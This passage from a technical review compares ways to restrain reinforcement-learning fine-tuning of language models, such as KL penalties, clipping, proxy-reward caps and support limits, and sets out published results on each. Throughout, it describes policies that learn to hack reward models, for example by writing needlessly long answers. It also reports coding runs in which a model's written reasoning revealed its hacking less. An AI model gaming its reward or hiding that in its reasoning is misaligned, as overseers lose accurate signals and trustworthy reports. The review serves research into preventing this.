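β × ( L(p) − L(p_ref) ) = −s × p(1 − p)

L is the log odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), and s is the strength of the reward's pull, with the same sign as J. If the reference policy is wrong 60% of the time and s is ten times β, the policy ends up wrong 22% of the time with a useful checker, compared with never if there were no penalty. With a misleading checker and an equally strong pull in the opposite direction, it ends up wrong 85% of the time instead of always. Both figures treat s as constant, although it varies with p in the full model. The penalty therefore limits both the harm from a bad checker and the benefit from a good one. This matches the earlier maths experiments, in which a KL penalty helped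 with a hackable judge and hurt with an answer check. But Rad and colleagues ran no experiments with a KL penalty, so their case for it is only theoretical.

### Capping the proxy reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, limited the proxy reward rather than how much the policy could change. They reasoned that if the true reward peaks at a certain proxy score, which they called the *proxy point*, training should aim for that score and go no higher.

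The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The stand-in for true reward was an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety, so no person judged the replies. When the researchers trained on either proxy alone without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

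Moskovitz and colleagues found the proxy points by comparing both proxy scores with the true-reward measure across several runs. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the targets found for each score separately. Their most successful method reversed the usual roles of reward and divergence by minimising KL divergence from the reference policy while holding each proxy score at its target, using one Lagrange multiplier per score.

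With a single proxy, this limit would lead to the same family of optimal policies as a KL penalty. With two proxies, the multipliers also set each proxy's weight, which can change during training. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better weighting rather than from the limit.

Over five seeds, the method scored higher on the true-reward measure than ordinary PPO, even though the researchers used ten preliminary runs to find good weights for PPO. The method was also steadier when they trained both three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Another version, closer to a conventional hard cap, maximised the proxy scores subject to ceilings on each score and on KL divergence. It did less well, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

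The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered one task, one small model and an automatic quality measure that a stronger policy might have learned to exploit. Finding the targets also requires access to the true reward. The researchers later searched for them within a single run, but they still had to evaluate the true-reward measure repeatedly during that run.

Limiting the proxy reward has another weakness, because very different policies can earn the same score. In the earlier example with a plain answer, a good answer and a hack, a ceiling of 0.3 permits a policy that gives the good answer 30% of the time and the plain answer otherwise, which has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.3. It also permits a policy that hacks 10% of the time and otherwise gives the plain answer, which has the same proxy reward but a true reward of −0.2.

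### Keeping to text the reward model knows

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found this weakness in practice. When they tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, it held the proxy reward near the ceiling, but the true reward kept changing. Their own method limits the policy to text resembling the reward model's training data, however far that is from the reference policy:

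1. The researchers give the reward model a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the responses used to train it.
2. During reinforcement learning, this output checks each token the policy writes. A token is *unsupported* if its predicted probability is zero. Neural networks rarely predict exactly zero, so in practice the check needs a cutoff.
3. After an unsupported token, the program sets the target for PPO's estimate of future reward to the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary targets.
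4. PPO updates the policy with these estimates, which discourages unsupported tokens.

Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, the policy converges to the best policy that produces only supported tokens. In real training, a network learns the estimates, so the rule acts more like a heavy penalty than a hard cap. The policy still produced some unsupported tokens, though their number stayed low throughout training.

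To check that support mattered, the researchers compared responses that policies had written during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens and 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and label 30,000 comparisons. Proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters were then trained on those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The support rule was compared with PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, PPO with a ceiling on the proxy reward, and two methods that combined four reward models. The proxy reward rose with all these alternatives, but with most of them the true reward eventually fell. With the support rule,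 both rewards rose for all three proxies, and the true reward ended higher than with any alternative. Since all the methods were built on PPO, the falls in true reward are further evidence that clipping alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

The researchers also tried several KL coefficients, and the penalised policies began to over-optimise at smaller divergences than the support-limited policy reached safely. Like the earlier results with reference resets, this suggests that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of the risk of over-optimisation. The reward model can score a policy's text accurately after the policy has moved a long way, and inaccurately after it has moved only a short way.

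The rule has a large gap, however, because a hack made of ordinary sentences can consist entirely of supported tokens. If the reward model prefers long answers because longer answers tended to win in its training data, the rule does not stop the policy from writing longer ones. Even on supported responses, the proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time. For unfamiliar prompts, there may be no response that the reward model can judge reliably. The true reward also came from another reward model, which is more consistent than people are.

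### Restraining both distances at once

He and colleagues, in their ICLR 2026 study, replaced the usual combination of a KL penalty and clipping with two penalties that share a single coefficient:

average A − β × ( α × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ π_prev) )

The weight α, between 0 and 1, splits the penalty between total drift from the reference policy and the size of each update. The researchers prove that this is the same as a single penalty towards a blend of the reference and previous policies, proportional to π_ref^α × π_prev^(1 − α). The blend moves as the previous policy improves, which gives the policy more room to change.

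We can work out how much more room this leaves from their formula for the optimal update. Each round multiplies the existing log ratio to the reference policy by 1 − α and adds A/β, where A is the advantage, apart from a constant. If every round reached its optimum and the advantages kept the same scale, the log ratio would settle at A/(αβ), which is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, settings the researchers used in some tests, the long-run penalty coefficient on total drift is only 0.005. At α = 0, nothing limits total drift.

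On the helpfulness task, lowering α improved performance until the researchers set it to 0. With nothing holding it close to the reference policy, the model began to hack the reward. Its responses became needlessly long, and 8% never produced the marker that ends a response. Each update was still restrained by a penalty rather than a hard cap, but the result directly shows that limiting the size of updates doesn't stop them from leading to reward hacking.

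For the main comparison, the researchers applied the two penalties through weighted supervised learning, a method they call DAR. The policy writes responses and then learns to imitate them. A response gets more weight the higher its advantage, and less if it has become much more likely than it was under the reference policy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful and harmless dialogue. In the first set-up, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses during training, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. The second used a newer policy, with Qwen3-32B as the scorer and GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the starting model's, averaged over three seeds. RLOO is a simpler policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

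| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Mean in second set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 82.6% |

In the first set-up, the researchers also tested methods that learn from pairwise preferences. Two that used a fixed dataset averaged 73% and 75%, and three that collected new responses during training averaged 83% to 85%. DAR's advantage was largest on summaries, and on harmlessness it was too small to distinguish from chance.

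The judges in this table were independent of the training reward, so the gains are not just higher proxy scores. But the first set-up's figures come from each method's best checkpoint, so a method that peaked early and then led to reward hacking would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. The results show how good each method can get, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it prevents hacking during long training.

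In the study's other comparison, PPO with both penalties beat standard PPO, but the judge was the same Qwen model that had supplied the training reward. A policy that had learned to exploit that model would also have won more comparisons. Of the two variants, the one that kept clipping did slightly better, but the difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts.

He and colleagues also plot reward against divergence and find that DAR earns more reward at a given divergence than the alternatives. For DAR, however, they plot a weighted sum of the divergences from the reference policy and the previous policy. If α is 0.1 and a policy is 20 nats from the reference policy and 0.1 nats from the previous one, it would appear at 2.1 nats, while a policy that had drifted equally far under an ordinary penalty would appear at 20. The plot therefore doesn't establish that DAR gets more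 reward from the same total drift.

The objective can't explain the whole gain either, because the switch to supervised learning clearly mattered for stability. When the researchers optimised the same two penalties with an ordinary policy gradient, the reward collapsed during training, and the PPO version varied much more between seeds than DAR did.

In a final test, they trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct against a 70-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, DAR won 54.2% of comparisons with the starting model, RLOO won 52.3% and GRPO won 50.5%. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, average response length rose from 1,340 to about 1,560 with GRPO and 1,580 with RLOO, but only to 1,358 with DAR. Writing longer responses is a common way to raise a reward model's score, so the smaller increase is a modest sign that DAR exploited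 the reward model less.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments compares a fixed β with an enforced KL budget at the same final divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues come closest. Their ordinary PPO runs approximated a budget by adapting β to keep divergence near a threshold, but the study included no fixed-β runs for comparison.

A direct trial would start every run from the same model and use the same proxy, prompts, learning rate and clipping. Researchers would train one group with several values of β and measure the resulting divergences on fresh responses, perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats. They would then train a second group with hard caps set at those values, using a multiplier to approach each cap and a stopping rule to enforce it. They would also need a third group, with no restraint except early stopping at the same divergences, to tell whether either defence does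 more than end training sooner.

The proxy would need a loophole that the researchers understand. For example, they could use programming tests with known gaps as the proxy and measure the true reward with a fuller, hidden set. They should not use the hidden tests to choose β, the budget or the checkpoint, and they should report the results on them throughout training. They should also vary how often the starting model uses the loophole, since both defences depend heavily on that.

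Three seeds per condition would probably be too few. In Ackermann and colleagues' small maths runs, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about nine seeds per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

Matching the final divergence would test whether a penalty and a cap lead to different policies, but it would hide the main practical advantage claimed for a cap, that it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. To test this, the researchers could double the proxy reward partway through some runs without adjusting β or the budget. The fixed-β policies should then drift further while the capped ones stay within their limit, and the researchers could use the hidden tests to check whether the extra drift did any harm.

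## What do the two cost in reward, output quality and stability?

When the reward is mostly accurate, there is little hacking to prevent, so a defence's drawbacks matter more. A KL penalty with a small β reduces reward only slightly, but a larger β can slow learning. Ordinary clipping can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Removing a restraint has made some runs collapse, mainly where successes were rare, advantage estimates were noisy or tasks took many turns. Several recent open models were trained without a KL penalty towards the reference policy but with a limit on each update.

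### Reward

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, also called DAPO, to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length. They argue that the penalty suits RLHF, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. They considered it unnecessary for teaching a model to write long chains of reasoning, because that training can move the model much further. The risk of reward hacking was also lower, because a program compared each answer with a known integer and gave 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, rose from near zero to 50%.

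How much a penalty would have held this model back depends on the penalty's form. Suppose a response is 16,000 tokens long, which DAPO allowed, and the policy has drifted by 0.02 nats per token, or 320 nats in total. Subtracting a penalty for the total drift at β = 0.04 lowers the reward by 12.8 points, while a right answer earns only 2 points more than a wrong one. GRPO's usual penalty doesn't build up like this, because each token's share affects only that token's update.

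The DAPO results don't measure the effect of removing the KL penalty. The team added five other changes to GRPO one at a time, which together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, but no step added or removed the penalty.

Lian varied only β while using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy was highest at β = 0.0075 and 0.01. Smaller values were no better, although they produced larger gradients. Accuracy was clearly lower at 0.04, the value DeepSeek had used for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The best β for one small model and one game may not suit others, but Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their maths runs, where β = 0.05 lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 percentage points.

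As in those runs, the penalty's effect on the optimal policy can't account for a large loss. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.04, the optimal policy is wrong less than 4% of the time, even under the swapped divergence that GRPO approximates. The penalty probably slowed learning instead, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

The cost of capping each update depends heavily on how wide the limits are. Wu and colleagues compared several limits on Qwen3-1.7B, with three runs for each. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition maths problems.

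| Limit on each update | Allowed probability ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clipping | 0.8 to 1.2 | 19.8% |
| Clip-Higher, usual setting | 0.8 to 1.28 | 18.1% |
| Clip-Higher, widened | 0.67 to 1.6 | 21.9% |
| Ordinary clipping, best of five widths | Tuned | 22.6% |
| k3 threshold | 0.67 to 1.42 | 23.4% |

Choosing a better clipping width improved ordinary clipping by almost 3 points. The k3 rule scored only 0.8 points higher than tuned clipping, less than the standard deviation of 1.0 between its own runs. A version based on the full KL divergence scored 19.1%, no better than untuned clipping, but it used the same threshold as the k3 rule and might have needed a different one. On Qwen3-8B, the k3 rule scored 34% and ordinary clipping 25%, but the researchers tuned the clipping width only on the smaller model, so some of that lead may come from the width.

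A cap can reduce accuracy by being too loose as well as too tight. When Wu and colleagues raised the k3 threshold from 0.05, accuracy improved until the threshold reached 0.07, then fell sharply.

Lian also compared whole algorithms. After training on Countdown, the same Qwen model answered these percentages of questions correctly on four benchmarks it had not trained on:

| Algorithm | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
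|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 23.3 | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| PPO, with a KL penalty | 50.3 | 25.1 | 36.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO, with a KL penalty | 50.8 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 28.2 |
| DAPO, without one | 53.3 | 25.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |

DAPO, tested without its rule for discarding prompts that the model always or never solves, came first or tied for first on every benchmark. But it also differs from GRPO in its clipping limits and in how it averages over long and short responses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

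### Range of answers

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures variety in token choices, and call a rapid fall *entropy collapse*. The loss of variety may not show up in average accuracy. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have an average accuracy of 50%. Given eight attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the second will still solve only the first. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts is called *pass@8*.

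Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the collapse to clipping. They first assigned rewards by coin flip. Such rewards contain no information, so without clipping the updates cancel out on average. Clipping upsets this balance by blocking only the updates that would move a ratio further outside the limits. The remaining updates therefore make a token less likely, on average, when its ratio is above the upper limit, and more likely when its ratio is below the lower one.

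The tokens outside the limits tend to be improbable, since a very common token's probability can't rise enough to pass the upper limit. The upper limit therefore reduces entropy by restricting how much more common improbable tokens can become, while the lower limit increases it by restricting how much rarer they can become.

The proof requires clipped tokens to be less probable than usual, in a particular average sense. Park and colleagues note that counterexamples exist, but the condition held throughout their random-reward training of two small models. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models despite the random rewards.

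DAPO introduced Clip-Higher in response to entropy collapse under ordinary clipping. It left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. Adding Clip-Higher raised entropy, and accuracy rose from 36% to 38%. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, the same setting lowered average accuracy and pass@8 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model but raised both on the 8-billion-parameter one.

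Park and colleagues instead removed the upper limit and tightened the lower one to 0.85. Accurate rewards reduce entropy on their own because they suppress wrong lines of reasoning, and the tighter lower limit offset this. An even tighter limit could make entropy grow out of control. On school-level maths problems, pass@8 declined during training with ordinary clipping but not with the adjusted limits. Average accuracy was about the same with both. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so a penalty isn't necessary to preserve variety.

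More entropy is not always better, however. When Lian added a bonus for entropy to PPO, the policy explored more but was less accurate.

A KL penalty should also preserve variety, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the reference policy's relative odds between equally good answers. Park and colleagues report that ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training, combined a KL penalty with a raised upper clipping limit to keep entropy stable. But neither they nor Lian measured pass@8 with and without a penalty.

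### Retained skills and readability

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the loss of old skills closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, so developers could estimate the loss without testing every old skill.

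This gives developers a reason to limit total drift even when the reward is accurate. It doesn't prove that a penalty helps, because a penalty may reduce learning along with forgetting. The experiment also measured KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the original model's responses.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original anyway. Among policies that do equally well on the new task, it usually finds one with a small divergence from the original, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to training on the model's own responses. Lambert also cites a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who changed the form of the directions after training, for example from "north" to "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on example solutions reduced it to 1.3%.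 Lian also found that DAPO training on a single arithmetic game, without a penalty, didn't lower any of the four general benchmark scores.

A KL penalty has not always been enough to preserve a model's skills. OpenAI used one to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, but performance on public language benchmarks still fell, so OpenAI also mixed in updates on pretraining text to recover it.

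Evidence on readability is limited. Lian found that with a small KL coefficient (β), GRPO produced shorter and less complete answers, sometimes with no reasoning at all. Lian calls this reward hacking and attributes it to GRPO's averaging over each response's tokens, which gives every token in a short correct answer a larger share of the update. If the answers are correct, accuracy doesn't suffer, but readers have less reasoning to follow. Increasing the reward for the required format countered the effect.

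DAPO reports the opposite problem. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and averaging the loss over each response meant that training discouraged these patterns too weakly. Giving every token in a batch equal weight kept response length from growing unhealthily. In both cases the remedy was a change to the reward or the averaging, not a KL penalty.

Neither project measured how often a model mixed languages or how easily people could follow its reasoning. Preserving the reference policy's style can have a drawback. In the UK AI Security Institute's coding runs, a KL penalty made the model's written reasoning reflect its hacking less.

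### Stability

In some of the clearest cases of collapse without a penalty, successes were rare. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to reverse strings made from two symbols. A response earned a reward only if every symbol was right. For a string of seven symbols, a random guess has a 1 in 128 chance of success, so about 94% of groups of eight guesses contain no success. The table gives the percentage of wrong responses after training with GRPO, averaged over 20 seeds.

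| Length of string | With a KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | Over 95 |

Without the penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training. Both versions used clipping, so clipping alone did not keep GRPO stable. Clipping worked better in PPO, which had an error of 12.0% on strings of seven symbols, but PPO also failed to learn strings of ten.

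Kaddour's penalty, with β = 0.04, measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch. RLHF usually penalises distance from an earlier trained model, but Kaddour's model started from random weights, so there was no earlier model to serve as a reference. The result is therefore evidence for restraining each update, but it provides little evidence about the value of staying near a reference policy.

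A further experiment suggests that the penalty restrains the policy through prompts on which every attempt fails. The advantages on these prompts are zero, so the first gradient step on them does nothing. But the program takes several steps on each batch, and updates from other prompts change the shared weights. On later steps, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour on the failed prompts. When Kaddour trained without groups of attempts that all failed or all succeeded, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

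Kaddour's own algorithm, TPO, limits policy change through its training target. It multiplies the previous policy's probability for each sampled response by an exponential factor that depends on the reward, then trains the policy to match the result. TPO's error stayed below 9% at all four lengths, but it exceeded 99% at length ten when Kaddour left the previous policy's probabilities out of the target. These results come from a tiny model that began with no skills, and Kaddour did not try removing GRPO's penalty with a pretrained language model.

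A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also stabilise training when the advantages are noisy. Lian trained DAPO with two responses per prompt and no penalty, and the policy drifted far, its updates were large and it performed poorly. Using more responses per prompt reduced the problem because it gives a better estimate of how each response compares with the average. The original DAPO experiments used sixteen, which may help explain why they worked without a penalty.

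Lambert and colleagues trained an agent called TMax to complete tasks in a computer terminal, using tools over many turns. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so their final recipe has no penalty. Training was stable on tasks with fewer than five turns and became more unstable beyond ten.

Lambert attributes these failures mainly to drift from the policy that generated the samples, including the mismatch between the software used to generate samples and the software used for training. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy addresses this drift only indirectly. It can slow the policy's movement, but it also discourages changes that improve the reward.

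### What developers of open models use

Some published recipes keep a KL penalty towards the reference policy and others don't, but all those in the table limit individual updates. The DAPO entry comes from its developers' own report, the GLM-5 and Kimi entries from Lambert, the DeepSeekMath entry from Lian, and the ProRL entry from Park and colleagues.

| Recipe | Penalty towards the reference policy | Limit on each update |
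|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Yes, β = 0.04 | Clipping |
| ProRL (2025) | Yes, with several resets of the reference policy | Clipping with a raised upper limit |
| DAPO (2025) | No | Clipping with a raised upper limit |
| GLM-5 (2026) | No | Masking |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | No | Masking |

The teams that dropped the KL penalty say they did so to help the model learn more, not to save memory. GLM-5's developers wanted faster improvement, DAPO's developers wanted room for long reasoning, and the TMax team got higher rewards without it.

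*Masking* removes a token from the update if its probability under the training software differs too much from its probability when the model generated it. Suppose the generating software gave a token 30% and the training software gives it 5%. If the advantage is positive, clipping would still let the update raise the token's probability, because that moves the ratio of the two probabilities back towards 1. Masking excludes the token whether the advantage is positive or negative. This is useful when the two pieces of software disagree, because an extreme ratio may then come from numerical error rather than from something the policy has learned.

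Training without a KL penalty can appear to go well for a long time. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model in which the reward from an automatic check climbed over about a million responses. Divergence from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated, even though nothing in the objective limited it. There was no matching run with a penalty, so the result shows only that the penalty wasn't essential in this case.

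These recipes may not be typical of the industry. Closed laboratories seldom disclose whether they use a KL penalty, and even developers who release their models can leave out important details. The DAPO paper criticises both OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model and DeepSeek's report on R1 for concealing key parts of the training. Its initial run with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model.

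### Computing costs

The main extra computing requirement of a KL penalty is memory for a second model, the reference policy. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, an 8-billion-parameter reference policy takes 16 gigabytes, and a trillion-parameter one takes 2 terabytes. The model being trained commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also stores gradients and optimiser statistics, so the reference policy adds roughly an eighth to that memory use.

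Developers can avoid most of the extra memory use by training small adapters and freezing the original weights, as Wu and colleagues did. Switching the adapters off gives the reference policy without a second copy of the model.

The reference policy also has to process every sampled response, which takes about a third as much arithmetic as one training pass over the same text. This is usually a small part of the total time. Most of the time goes on generating the responses, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. A total-drift cap based on KL divergence needs the same reference policy but can run it less often, since a stopping rule uses it only at each check.

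Clipping uses far fewer computing resources because the program needs only the probability that the previous policy gave each sampled token. For a 20,000-token response, that is 20,000 numbers, or 40 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Wu and colleagues rate the k3 rule's resource use as equally low, since it needs the same numbers.

Exact limits on the divergence need more memory and computation because they compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. With 152,000 possible tokens, a 20,000-token response has about 3 billion probabilities, which take up 6 gigabytes. TROLL stores at most 64 tokens per position, which reduces this to 1.3 million probabilities, or about 8 megabytes including the labels that identify the tokens. The program must then search for the right projection wherever the policy exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues rate the computation needed for large vocabularies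 as moderate for methods that compute the full divergence, and rate TRPO as the most computationally demanding method.

### The three costs compared

The table covers training with mostly accurate rewards. A dash marks a cost that none of the experiments discussed here measured directly.

| Defence | Reward | Output quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the reference policy | Little loss at β near 0.01, clear losses at 0.04 and 0.05 in some small models | Fuller answers than with a very small β in one study; effect on pass@8 and language mixing: — | Steadier with noisy advantages and in long agent tasks |
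| Total-drift cap | — | — | — |
| KL penalty towards the previous policy | Far fewer errors when successes were rare | — | Prevented GRPO's collapse in a tiny model |
| Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | Almost 3 points below the best width in one small model | Lower entropy and declining pass@8 | Did not prevent collapse when successes were rare |
| Clipping with adjusted limits | Gains or losses, depending on the model | Can preserve pass@8; readability: — | Entropy can grow out of control if the lower limit is too tight |
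| Limits closer to a true trust region | Gains over ordinary clipping, but no clear gain over tuned clipping in the one study that tested it | Higher pass@8 than ordinary clipping in one study; readability: — | Often steadier than ordinary clipping |
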